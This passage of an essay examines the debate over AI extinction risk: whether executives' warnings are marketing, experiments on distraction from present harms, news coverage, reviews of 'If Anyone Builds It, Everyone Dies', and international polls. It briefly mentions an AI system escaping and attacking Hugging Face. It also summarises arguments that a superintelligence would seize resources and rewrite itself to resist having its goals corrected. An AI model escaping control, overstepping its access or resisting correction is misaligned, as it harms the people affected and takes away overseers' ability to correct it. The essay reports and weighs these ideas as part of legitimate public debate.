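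This is good evidence that the companies didn't invent the fear. It doesn't establish Alexander's stronger claim that outsiders are just as concerned as insiders, because he gives no comparable figure for company researchers. Hinton is also an awkward example of an outsider, since he worked at Google until he resigned to speak freely. Marshall could object that many independent voices belong to the same subculture, but that can't explain all of the worry, because researchers who had barely thought about the subject gave the same median risk as everyone else. Bender and Ball would object that writing papers about AI doesn't make anyone an authority on human extinction.

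Alexander mentions only in passing that Yann LeCun runs a $3 billion AI company and isn't worried. This may be his best evidence against the claim that the warnings are advertising. If warnings of doom helped sell AI, the people with the most AI to sell should all be giving them, but LeCun, Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang play the danger down. Such warnings can therefore be at most one of several ways to sell AI.

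He next argued that company leaders voiced these fears before they had companies. Amodei took part in a long debate about the risk from superintelligence in October 2013, when OpenAI did not exist and he had no job in technology. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race and hoped rival organisations could cooperate. That year he hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested a coalition of AI labs that would work with an international body like NATO. Hedley told The New Yorker that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept asking how the company could raise more money and win. If Hedley's account is accurate, the executive most interested in money saw little commercial use for these fears.

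Amodei therefore can't have made up his fear to sell Claude. But Seymour and Ball already accept that the warnings are sincere, and sincere people can still owe their position to what they believe. Suppose 100 people want to found AI companies, and ten of them sincerely think AI will either save the world or end it. If investors like to back founders who describe AI as momentous, those ten will raise more than a tenth of the money. Years later, believers like them will run many of the biggest companies, and their fear will have helped them raise money without anyone lying.

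Finally, Alexander argued that the alleged plots would be "incredibly dumb". The September warnings do look like bad advertising. Lennard conceded that AI stocks had fallen, and within days a senator had promised to ban superintelligence and the White House was attacking effective altruism. A few days of share prices are weak evidence, though, especially as neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had yet sold shares to the public.

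Regulatory capture could make business sense for a large company. If safety audits cost $20 million a year, a company with sales of $20 billion would spend 0.1% of its revenue on them, while a start-up with sales of $40 million would spend half. The large company might welcome the rule for that reason, even if it also sincerely wanted the audits. The objection that such a strategy would be foolish counts only against the claim that companies planned it, and companies can also gain from things nobody planned.

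### How to tell belief from benefit

Executives can both believe their warnings and profit from them, so more quotations from worried executives won't do much to show whether the warnings are advertising. Comparing what they say in public with what they say in private would help more. If the warnings are advertising, executives should sound more frightened in front of customers than among colleagues. Coxon reported the opposite, but he is one witness, and internal messages released in a lawsuit would be better evidence.

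Another test of a company's motives is which rules it supports. A company that only wants an advantage will favour rules that hurt its rivals more than itself, and will lose interest once the rules threaten its own products. Anthropic's promise to let outside evaluators in is evidence against that motive, although it is a much smaller sacrifice than stopping would be.

Many people ask why anyone who fears AI keeps building it. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, takes the danger seriously. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), he wrote that a natural first reaction to such people is to wonder whether they belong to "some kind of death cult". He was replying to Alexander, who had argued that worried employees should not automatically quit and speak out. Alexander wanted to keep open a plan in which careful companies build dangerous AI before anyone else, then use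 their lead to make it safer. Buterin thought this was in practice the same as openly domineering plans to get there first, because both assume that the right people will win.

A person can sincerely fear advanced AI and still build it if they are sure that somebody else will, so building it isn't proof of bad faith. But the same reasoning would justify almost anything a leading company wanted to do. Outsiders who can't tell whether an executive is sincere have good reason to ask for checks that don't depend on sincerity, such as independent testing.

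Tone is an even poorer test of sincerity. Surgeons talk calmly about death, and few patients doubt their sincerity because of it. Wennerberg presumed that safety researchers believe what they say, but thought they fail to convince people partly because they discuss the apocalypse in calm, clinical terms. By contrast, he observed, nobody accuses Stop AI's activists of faking.

### The Hoes and Gilardi experiments

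If the charge of distraction is right, people who hear warnings about extinction should care less about AI's present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards.

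Participants came from Prolific, an opt-in pool, and nobody took part in more than one study. The samples were balanced by sex and ideology. The first study, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read five about AI's immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi took real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of The New York Times, so that differences in style wouldn't affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant their impact would be.

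The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The next table shows their effect on ratings of immediate harms, the subject of the critics' claim. The P value is the chance of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the many hypotheses tested. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

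| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | 1 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1–10) | 3 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1–10) | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
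| Impact (1–10) | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven effects are increases, including the only one that clearly passes the usual test for statistical significance. In the third study, people also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, regardless of which headlines they had read.

The exception is the second study's fall of 0.42 points, which only just missed the usual threshold and didn't recur in the third study. The published P values imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points on each of the two impact estimates. The average of the two is a fall of about 0.15 points, with a margin of about 0.2. So the experiments are good evidence against a large loss of concern, but they don't rule out a small drop in how serious people think present harms would be. The paper's title makes a stronger claim than its text, which reports no consistent evidence of distraction.

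The result is more persuasive because at least one of the researchers, Hoes, had little sympathy for talk of extinction. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a reply from the safety side, objected that she had announced the findings with the phrase "sci-fi doom". But the post went too far in treating the claim about distraction as simply untrue. Hoes was more careful in a University of Zurich press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

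Five headlines are also far less exposure than a month of news. The published conclusion rests on separate ratings, so a participant could give every danger a high score without having to choose between them. But attention is limited, and someone who spends an evening reading about Coxon can't spend it reading about facial recognition.

### Journalists, funders and legislators

Buolamwini worried about money and lawmaking, which no survey of the public can test. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, points out that the Zurich experiments count against distraction in individual minds but leave open who sets the agenda, which projects get funding, whom governments treat as experts, and what regulators look at.

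The evidence from 2023 is mixed. President Biden's executive order on AI that October dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs, although fear of extinction had been in the news for months. At the British government's AI Safety Summit in November, three of the four round tables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk. The organisers said they chose that focus because other forums were better placed to handle present harms.

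The Ford Foundation didn't stop its grants either. It gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, almost four times as much per year. But the foundation may have planned the second grant before the spring of 2023, and nobody knows how large it would have been if warnings of extinction had never made the news.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the critics' argument into steps and examines whether each alleged effect exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. One step is that talk of extinction increases hype and investment. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT increased both investment and fear. Even if fear attracted money to AI, more investment wouldn't necessarily take attention away from present harms, and might create more harms for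 people to object to.

The events of September 2026 would allow a better test. A researcher could count the hours that congressional committees spent on fraud, bias and workers' rights before and after the resignation, and do the same for subjects unrelated to AI. If the hours spent on present harms fell while those spent on unrelated subjects held steady, that would strongly support Buolamwini's argument.

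### How many people share the suspicion

The September Politico poll also found that 26% thought AI leaders were warning about existential risk as a marketing stunt, according to *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026). Landymore concluded that the public by and large believes the leaders. That conclusion is too generous to them, because Landymore gives no figures for the other answers, and the remaining 74% may include many people who weren't sure.

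In the same poll, 22% said AI posed a very small risk to humanity or none. They could be largely the same people as the 26%. If so, they may distrust the executives because they don't believe in the danger, rather than the reverse. Carol, the invented bookkeeper, fits neither group well, since she shares some of the concern and still distrusts the executives. Pollsters could capture her view by asking separately whether AI leaders believe their warnings and whether they profit from them.

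No good national poll seems to have asked whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms or is a bid for control. General questions about trust are a poor substitute. YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders of major AI* (2026) asked Americans such a question in November, but people can distrust a chief executive over privacy, pay or politics without suspecting that the warnings are an attempt to write the rules.

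Few people seem to see present harms and loss of control as competing concerns. In the poll that Ortutay and Sanders reported, Americans were about as keen to protect workers as to keep AI under human control.

### Attempts at common ground

Several scholars have tried to connect the two sets of fears. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that today's systems can make a catastrophe more likely without becoming superintelligent. For example, if AI-generated falsehoods weaken trust in government, a country may handle the next pandemic or nuclear crisis worse. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, whom Hoes and Gilardi cite, distinguishes decisive risks, such as a sudden AI takeover, from accumulative ones, in which many smaller harms gradually weaken a society. On either view, work on misinformation also addresses existential risk.

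This has limits, since a critic who thinks bias matters because it hurts people now may not like to hear that it matters because it could contribute to extinction. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* adds that neither side pays enough attention to the global South, where, it argues, misinformation can do far more damage.

*Big bang, low bar* answers Nature's editorial more directly and asks why people shouldn't care about both kinds of danger. As its title suggests, a large enough danger deserves attention even if it is unlikely. That is a good reason not to dismiss the risk of extinction, but it doesn't help a foundation decide how to divide its budget.

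People agree more easily on practical measures because they can support the same rule for different reasons. Mitchell criticized OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack for lacking proper security. Someone who fears extinction would add that the next escaped system may be harder to stop. Both would want an outside inspector to check the safeguards before the next test.

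## The press and the book If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

Several of these critics blamed journalists as well as executives. They thought reporters repeated frightening predictions and neglected the harm AI already does. Researchers can check part of that complaint by counting how often newspapers cover each.

### How content analysis works

Content analysis is the systematic coding of texts, such as news stories, into categories that can be counted. A researcher first chooses outlets, dates and search terms. A search of The New York Times can't reveal much about local television. The researcher then writes a codebook, which defines each category and explains how to classify borderline cases, such as whether a story about AI-designed germs counts as extinction, misuse or both. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) describes one scheme with four narratives: existential risk, acceleration,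 immediate risks to society, and a balance of risks. Two people then code the same stories separately. If they often disagree, the definitions are probably too vague.

Counting how often the coders agree makes them look more reliable than they are, especially when a category is rare. Suppose two coders each read the same 100 stories and each label 7 as being about extinction, but only 2 of their choices match. They agree on those 2 stories and on the 88 that neither labelled, so their raw agreement is 90%. Yet if they had each picked 7 stories at random, they would still have agreed on about 87. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

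kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87) ≈ 0.23

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so these coders' agreement was poor. Media researchers often use Krippendorff's alpha, which works on the same principle, and usually hope for at least 0.8.

Many researchers now compare a language model's answers with human ones on a sample, then have the model code thousands of stories. Recall is the share of true cases that the model identifies, and precision is the share of the cases it identifies that are true. The F1 score combines the two on a scale from 0 to 1.

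### How much of the news is about extinction

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) analysed English-language news from 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. It used OpenAI's GPT-4o to find 16,312 articles that described a negative effect of AI and to sort the effects into categories. One article could fall into several categories.

| Type of harm | Share of articles on AI's negative effects |
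|---|---|
| Societal, such as job losses and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance on AI | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as abusive images | 8.3% |
| Existential, including loss of control | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

Societal harms appeared in seven times as many articles as existential risk. Fewer than 3% of the 42,853 AI articles the researchers could download discussed existential risk. These figures make it hard to argue that coverage of extinction had crowded present harms out of the news, though pollution could be an exception.

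The 7.2% figure is a rough estimate. Two of the researchers agreed closely when they coded 1,060 harms (alpha of 0.97), but they had also written some of the definitions, so outsiders might agree less. GPT-4o's average F1 across all the original categories was only 0.60. The researchers kept the six categories in which its recall was at least 70%, but its precision in some of those was only in the low to mid 60s. If GPT-4o found 90% of the existential stories, but only 62% of the stories it flagged were existential, the true share would be about 5%.

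Paywalls and missing pages also kept the researchers from downloading about three-quarters of the articles they wanted. And a count of articles gives a front-page story the same weight as a short item that few people read.

The choice of categories can change the result even more. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a study of six countries, placed 20% of US articles about AI's harms under "AI system safety, failures and limitations". That category also includes systems that just don't work well, so a campaigner who quoted the 20% as the share about dangerous AI would overstate it. Within the category, left-leaning outlets wrote mostly about flimsy safeguards and other weaknesses, while right-leaning ones concentrated on AI that might wipe out humanity.

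In the 27-country study, right-leaning outlets also covered existential risk in a slightly larger share of their articles on harms (9.1%) than left-leaning outlets did (6.8%). In the American sample, right-leaning outlets also wrote more than any other group about misuse and discrimination. But two outlets with the same count for discrimination can have opposite complaints. Many of the right-leaning outlets' examples were about governments making AI "woke" or chatbots treating conservatives unfairly, while left-leaning outlets reported on facial recognition that led to a wrongful arrest.

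### Tone, sources and labels

North American news outlets cover AI more negatively than outlets in China, India and the Middle East do, but they cover other subjects more negatively still. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) compared 8,924 articles about AI with 4,000 on other subjects from the same 12 English-language outlets across these four regions. GPT-4o and Google's Gemini summarised the moral of each story and rated its tone. About 33% of North American articles on AI were negative, compared with 13% to 15% in the other regions. Among North American articles on other subjects, 41% were negative.

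North American stories about AI were also 15 points more likely to have a cautionary moral. The gap shrank to 5 points when Piper and Pearman adjusted for tone, and they concluded that general negativity accounts for much of it. But some articles are negative because they warn about AI, so the adjustment may remove too much of the gap, and the comparison with other news is better evidence.

Comparisons with different countries give different results. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) cites a study in which US articles about generative AI were more positive than those from other English-speaking countries, mostly because of local and specialised outlets. In another study it cites, 47% of articles centred on AI explicitly addressed data-related risks. That is far more than the share about extinction, and newspapers can cover AI's risks seriously without mentioning extinction.

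Coverage seems to have become more negative since ChatGPT came out. Piper and Pearman cite *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) for this. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* examines leading American, Dutch and Brazilian newspapers from June 2020 to September 2023. It finds that journalists wrote about AI with fascination but also unease about where it was going, and often presented its advance as inevitable.

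The people quoted in AI coverage tend to come from the industry. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* reviews research finding that companies, rather than critics, lead the coverage. *Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian News* (2024) links the optimistic tone of some coverage to the choice of sources. The Reuters Institute also discusses Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who argues that an "AI panic" in the press diverts attention from present harms. That argument may hold for the most dramatic stories but not for typical coverage.

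Less is known about who speaks in stories about extinction. *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making*, Horvathova's master's dissertation at the London School of Economics, aimed to identify the leading and missing voices in British coverage. Its title suggests that men dominate. A larger study could record every speaker's employer and opinion to test the complaint that reporters rely too much on people who build AI.

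Nobody seems to have counted how often journalists call safety advocates researchers, campaigners or doomers, but headlines offer plenty of examples. The Atlantic article *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (Wong, 2025) uses "doomers" in its headline, although the line below describes them as "harder to dismiss". Religion News Service quoted a harsher line from Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, "Scratch a Doomer and find a Booster". Editors often write the headlines, so a good codebook for counting these labels would treat headlines separately from articles.

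The large samples from Allaham's team and from Piper and Pearman all end in autumn 2024. They therefore include no coverage of Jacob Coxon's resignation or of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which had brought the argument about human extinction from AI to general readers a year before he resigned.

### The book and its reviewers

Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on 16 September 2025. They argue that developers grow AI systems through training rather than design them, so nobody understands the resulting numbers or can choose the system's goals. They also say that training favours systems that pursue goals, because those perform better. In their view, a superintelligent system whose goals differed from ours would seek the resources we live on, and it would beat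 us as surely as a chess program beats a person, even if nobody can predict the moves. They want the world to halt large-scale development of general AI.

The verdicts of the main reviews fell into three groups:

- Favourable: The Guardian, The Times, the San Francisco Chronicle, Kirkus Reviews and Booklist praised the book. Paul Wood called it important in The Spectator.
- Mixed: Shakeel Hashim, in Transformer's *Book Review*, accepted the warning but found the book a chore to read. Publishers Weekly admired its urgency and wanted more opposing views. Ian Leslie in The Observer, Gary Marcus in The Times Literary Supplement and Steven Levy in Wired took the subject seriously without accepting the conclusion.
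- Unfavourable: Stephen Marche in The New York Times, Adam Becker in The Atlantic and Jacob Aron in New Scientist rejected it. So did Watkins (2025), in *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, for the New Statesman, Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* and Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*. Grace Byron's review for The Washington Post, excerpted in Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Could AI be a truly apocalyptic threat?*, was also mostly critical. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, criticised it from inside the movement, in the effective altruist magazine Asterisk. The Spectator published a hostile review too, James Ball (2025), in *The end is nigh*.

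The hostile reviewers objected to quite different things.

| Reviewer | The argument | The writing | The authors and their circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marche | Key terms undefined | Like being stuck with students on mushrooms | Compared the book to a Scientology manual |
| Becker | No scientific case | Rambling and condescending | Earnest, and not grifters |
| Aron | "Fatally flawed" | Extremely readable | – |
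| Byron | Not all equally convincing | Too many parables, vague instructions | "Aggrieved patriarchs" |
| Watkins | Left open | Best when it is science fiction | An "often racist cult" |
| Ball | Skips essential steps | Parables like a school play | Listed links to a fraud and a violent cult |
| Collier | Premises not fully explained | Less coherent than earlier work | Unable to change their minds |
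| Reason | Thought experiments instead of evidence | – | – |

Another reader might fill in some of these cells differently. The outlets' politics don't predict their verdicts of the book well, since the left-wing New Statesman and the libertarian Reason were both hostile, and The Spectator published opposite opinions.

### Objections to the argument

Ball made one of the more substantial objections. He accepted that AI had advanced faster than expected and that nobody fully understands it, but thought the book jumped from there to an AI that could easily kill us all, without showing why every safeguard must fail or why such an AI would necessarily want us dead. The title of Kraus (2025), *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, makes a similar point more mildly. If the questions are unsettled, neither the book's near-certainty nor confidence that all will be well is justified.

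Others wanted evidence, including Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who objected in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that nothing could prove the book's story wrong. They have a stake in the dispute, since they run the AI company Mechanize and are used to hearing that their work will destroy the world. Nobody can experiment on a superintelligence that doesn't exist, but people can test some of the book's premises on weaker systems. The Hugging Face attack supports the premise that developers can't fully control what their agents do, but it doesn't show that a stronger system would kill everyone.

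Leslie also doubted that superintelligence was imminent. That objection misses the title's claim, which is only about what happens if someone builds it. The commentator Matthew Yglesias, in a comment that the blogger thezvi collected in *Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Anyone Dies*, also doubted that superintelligence was coming soon, but agreed that releasing it with today's understanding would be profoundly dangerous.

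The economist Robin Hanson objected that the book's reasoning would make almost any large change fatal to everything we value. He also doubted two claims he attributed to the book: that training reveals nothing about what an AI will want later, and that people would lose all influence once it became powerful. thezvi, who admires the book, replied that it never makes the first claim but defends the second at length.

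Emmett Shear endorsed the book on its website but disagreed with Yudkowsky. Shear thought the danger comes from giving a superintelligent system a fixed goal, so designers should find a way to give it goals that are stable but can change. Yudkowsky replied that designers would face the same problem with the rule for changing goals. They would still have to get it right, and a system with the wrong rule wouldn't let them correct it. If the goals could change without any consistent rule, the system's current goals would conflict with its future ones, and it would rewrite itself to stop that.

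Janus, a pseudonymous writer on AI, thought Yudkowsky was too pessimistic about systems nobody can write down formally. Evidence from recent models had made Janus more hopeful that developers could get the target right, although Janus admitted that nobody fully understands why. This disagreement about evidence was much more useful than the argument about the parables.

The book's proposed remedy drew separate objections. Ball thought that threatening military strikes on countries that keep developing AI could start a nuclear war, and Levy found the proposals even less plausible than the catastrophe. Both objections could be correct without the book being wrong about the danger.

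### Objections to the authors

Watkins's piece is the clearest example of an attack on the authors themselves. He attributed Yudkowsky's fear to grief over his brother's death and a wider terror of dying, then wrote that he himself couldn't tell whether AI would one day kill us all. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* argues instead that all that matters is whether the book is right.

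Readers who can't judge a technical argument have some reason to consider who is making it. If true, Collier's charge that the authors can't update their beliefs would be a reason to trust their judgement less, but the crimes of people who once liked Yudkowsky's *Harry Potter* fan fiction are irrelevant.

In a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for a British medical journal's website, Lawson (2025) almost blushed to write down the book's message because it seemed so melodramatic. The book is blunt on purpose because, as Scott Alexander explains in his review on Astral Codex Ten, MIRI thinks the public is tired of cautious, focus-grouped messages and might act if someone made the case plainly. Yudkowsky and Soares also believe what they are saying, so they had no wish to soften it. But a reviewer for Arc noted that they play down their transhumanism, the hope that people will re-engineer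 themselves into something more intelligent, to build a wider coalition.

The book's supporters answered the newspapers more often than its authors did. Steven Adler, whose comments thezvi also collected, pointed out that the book defines superintelligence on page 4 and intelligence on page 20, although The New York Times claimed it defines neither. Other supporters conceded that the parables made the book hard to read, so not all the complaints about style came from people looking for an excuse to dismiss the danger.

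### How many people it reached

The book appeared on two New York Times bestseller lists dated 5 October 2025. The lists don't give the number of copies sold, and no sales total seems to be public. By about March 2026, 12,705 people on Goodreads, a site where readers keep lists of books, had marked it as one they wanted to read, and 1,777 were reading it. Goodreads users are keen readers, and marking a book as one they want to read doesn't mean they will finish it.

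No national poll seems to have asked about the book either. Even if half a million American adults had read it, they would be about one in 500, so a survey of 2,000 people would include about four of them. Many more people probably saw a review or the title. A pollster who wanted to measure that should also ask about an invented title to check for false recognition, as Rethink Priorities did with an invented movement.

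### Whether coverage leads opinion or follows it

Americans' concern about AI barely changed between the Pew polls taken before and after the book came out. This is only weak evidence that the book had little effect on the public, because Pew asked about AI in daily life, and a book about extinction could have changed what people fear without changing their answer to that question.

In September 2026 much of the press covered a story that had already spread. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described an online panic already under way the day after Coxon's thread. Articles like this may still have introduced the subject to people who don't use X. The press and the public could also have been reacting to the same event, with newspapers publishing sooner than pollsters.

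*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) reviews European evidence linking differences in news framing to differences in public attitudes. The framing may shape the attitudes, but worried people may also choose worrying news, and editors may give readers what they already believe. Surveys taken once can't separate these possibilities. Carol, the invented bookkeeper, might click on a story about lost jobs because she is already anxious about her daughter, and be no more anxious after reading it.

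The Zurich experiments avoided this problem by assigning headlines at random, and the extinction headlines did make people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. The experiments show that coverage can change answers within minutes, but not whether the effect lasts or whether those people would have read the stories outside the experiment.

Comparing daily polls with daily counts of stories would show whether public concern or press coverage usually changes first. A group of newspapers could provide better evidence of cause by agreeing to publish major articles about AI risk in randomly chosen weeks, which researchers could compare with the others. Random timing would keep public concern and outside events from determining when the articles ran.

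A researcher could also test the effect of the book itself by offering free copies to a random half of a large sample. Suppose 30% of those offered a copy read it, compared with 1% of the rest, and six months later concern about extinction is 3 points higher in the group offered copies. If the offer affects concern only by getting people to read the book, the additional 29% who read it account for the whole difference, so the book raised their concern by about 10 points. With 1,000 people in each group, the margin of error on the 3-point difference would be over 4 points, too large to be sure of any effect. With about 5,000 in each, it would be 2 points.

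## Publics outside the United States

Almost every poll described so far is American, and Americans are among the people most worried about AI. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) compared 25 countries using Pew's question about whether people feel more concerned or more excited about AI in daily life. In the median country, 34% were more concerned, 16% were more excited and 42% felt both equally. The share who were more concerned was highest in the United States and Italy, at 50%, and lowest in South Korea, at 16%.

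Ipsos (2026) surveyed 23,532 adults under 75 in 32 countries in March and April 2026 for its yearly AI Monitor and found a rather different ranking. It asked separately whether products and services that use AI made people nervous and whether they made people excited, so the same person could say yes to both. Canada and Australia were the most nervous countries, and Israel was the least nervous.

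| Country | More concerned than excited (Pew, 2025) | Nervous (Ipsos, 2026) | Excited (Ipsos, 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | 64% | 33% |
| Italy | 50% | 45% | 47% |
| Australia | 49% | 67% | 36% |
| Brazil | 48% | 41% | 52% |
| Canada | 45% | 67% | 26% |
| Britain | 39% | 62% | 29% |
| Japan | 28% | 31% | 47% |
| Israel | 21% | 30% | 39% |
| India | 19% | 63% | 79% |
| South Korea | 16% | 40% | 74% |
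| China | – | 40% | 83% |

India is near the bottom of Pew's ranking of countries by worry about AI and fifth from the top of Ipsos's. Brazil and Italy are near the top for Pew and below average for Ipsos. Across the 22 countries in both surveys, the correlation between the two measures is only about 0.4, or just under 0.6 without India. Claims that one country fears AI more than another are therefore fairly safe for Canada and Japan, but not for Brazil and India.

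Two more surveys, published five days apart in September 2026, led to opposite headlines. Pew surveyed 37 countries, and *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reported pessimism about jobs and inequality. Gallup also surveyed 37 countries, and *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reported that optimism outweighed concern. Positive feelings outnumbered negative ones in 34 of the countries Gallup surveyed, according to *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026). In Pew's 2025 survey, excited people outnumbered concerned ones in only two of 25 countries, Israel and South Korea.

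The wording probably explains much of this. Pew asks about the "increased use" of AI in daily life, which may make people think of something they didn't ask for. Both organisations did find more worry in richer or Western countries. Pew finished its interviews in June and Ipsos in April, so neither survey captures reactions abroad to Jacob Coxon's resignation.

Some of the disagreement comes from asking people about something they barely know. Lau and Nugroho warn in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* that a question that is easy in one country can confuse people in another. In 2025, only 46% of Indians told Pew they had heard or read even a little about AI, and 26% gave none of the three answers to its question about concern and excitement. Pew's published figure for Indians who were mainly concerned was 19%, but excluding those who gave none of the three answers raises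 it to 26%. A year later, 82% of Ipsos's Indian respondents said they had a good understanding of what AI is. Awareness can't have grown that fast, so the two pollsters were probably reaching different kinds of people.

### Income

National income is the most common explanation for the pattern. Economics Observatory's *Who trusts AI* plots answers from an earlier Ipsos survey against GDP per head and finds that richer countries are consistently more pessimistic, with English-speaking ones standing out. *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a 47-country study by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, found that 39% of people in advanced economies trust AI systems, compared with 57% in emerging ones. The difference remained after controlling for age and education, so the younger populations of emerging economies don't fully explain it.

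But a country's income seems to be more closely related to hope about AI than to fear of it. These are the average results for Ipsos's 32 countries, grouped by language and World Bank income category.

| Group | Countries | Nervous | Excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, Canada, Britain, Ireland, Australia, New Zealand | 6 | 65% | 35% |
| Other high-income countries | 14 | 45% | 45% |
| Middle-income countries | 12 | 49% | 67% |

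Outside the six English-speaking countries, people in rich countries were slightly less nervous about AI than people in middle-income ones, and much less excited. In Pew's 2025 data, the share of people who were mainly concerned was 36% in the median high-income country and 31% in the median middle-income country, a small gap.

It isn't clear why the English-speaking countries stand out. Most leading AI companies announce their products and discuss their fears about AI in English, so people in those countries may hear more about both. This is only a guess, and comparing English-language and French-language news within Canada might be an easy way to start checking it.

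### Work, trust and the habit of agreeing

Experience of AI at work follows a similar pattern. In China, 90% of workers told Ipsos that AI had saved them time in the past year, as did 83% in India, 45% in Britain and 38% in Germany. Across the 32 countries, the share of workers who said they had saved time correlates strongly with the share of people who are excited about AI (0.88), but not with the share who are nervous about it (0).

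The link between good experiences with AI and enthusiasm for it doesn't show that the experiences cause the enthusiasm, since people who like AI will use it more and give it more credit. Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* reports that 82% of people in emerging economies had benefited from AI, compared with 65% in advanced ones. Nicole Gillespie, who led the study, thought these greater benefits were the likely reason people in emerging economies trusted AI more. Surveying the same workers before and after their employers introduce AI could test that, but her study surveyed people only once.

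Trust in government may also affect how concerned people are about AI. In Pew's 2025 survey, 89% of Indians and 22% of Greeks trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, and Greeks were far more concerned about AI than Indians were. Ipsos describes the United States as an outlier that combines low trust with high nervousness. The link is less clear within the United States, where Republicans in early 2025 trusted their country to regulate AI much more than Democrats did, yet the two parties were about equally concerned that June. Democrats became more worried than Republicans only later, so distrust may take time to have an effect, or something else may have worried them.

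The remaining explanation is that people use survey scales differently, because agreement bias may be stronger in some countries than in others. Ipsos put these two statements to everyone:

- "I don't always trust AI tools, but I use them anyway"
- "I trust AI tools, so I don't check their work"

In India, 67% agreed with the first statement and 63% with the second, so at least 30% agreed with both, although the statements nearly contradict each other. In China, at least 31% agreed with both. In Britain, 50% agreed with the first and 20% with the second, so possibly nobody agreed with both.

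Subtracting the nervous share from the excited share removes much of this problem, because someone who says yes to everything adds equally to both. On that measure China scores +43, India and Japan +16, Britain −33 and Canada −41. The contrast between China and the English-speaking countries remains, but India no longer looks unusually emotional. The habit of agreeing may also explain part of the link between saved time and excitement.

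The surveys discussed here don't thoroughly test any of these explanations. The Melbourne study's controls for age and education rule out one rival account, and the rest of the evidence is correlations between countries. A pollster could test for the habit of agreeing by asking a random half of each country's sample whether AI makes them nervous and the other half whether it leaves them calm. If most people in both halves said yes, the nervousness figure would be a poor measure of how nervous people are.

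### Differences within countries

Knowing someone's nationality reveals little about what they think of AI. In *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence*, Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro (2026) analysed 2024 data from 29 countries on people's views of job losses, driverless cars and robotic surgery. Differences between countries accounted for only about 5 to 7% of the variation in answers.

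A rough version of the same calculation works for Ipsos's figures. For a yes-or-no question that divides people about evenly, the share of variation due to country is

share = (standard deviation of the national percentages)² / 0.25

Countries again differ more in excitement than in nervousness. National nervousness has a standard deviation of 10 points, so differences between countries account for 0.10² / 0.25, or 4%, of the variance in individual answers. For excitement, the standard deviation is 16.4 points and the share is 11%.

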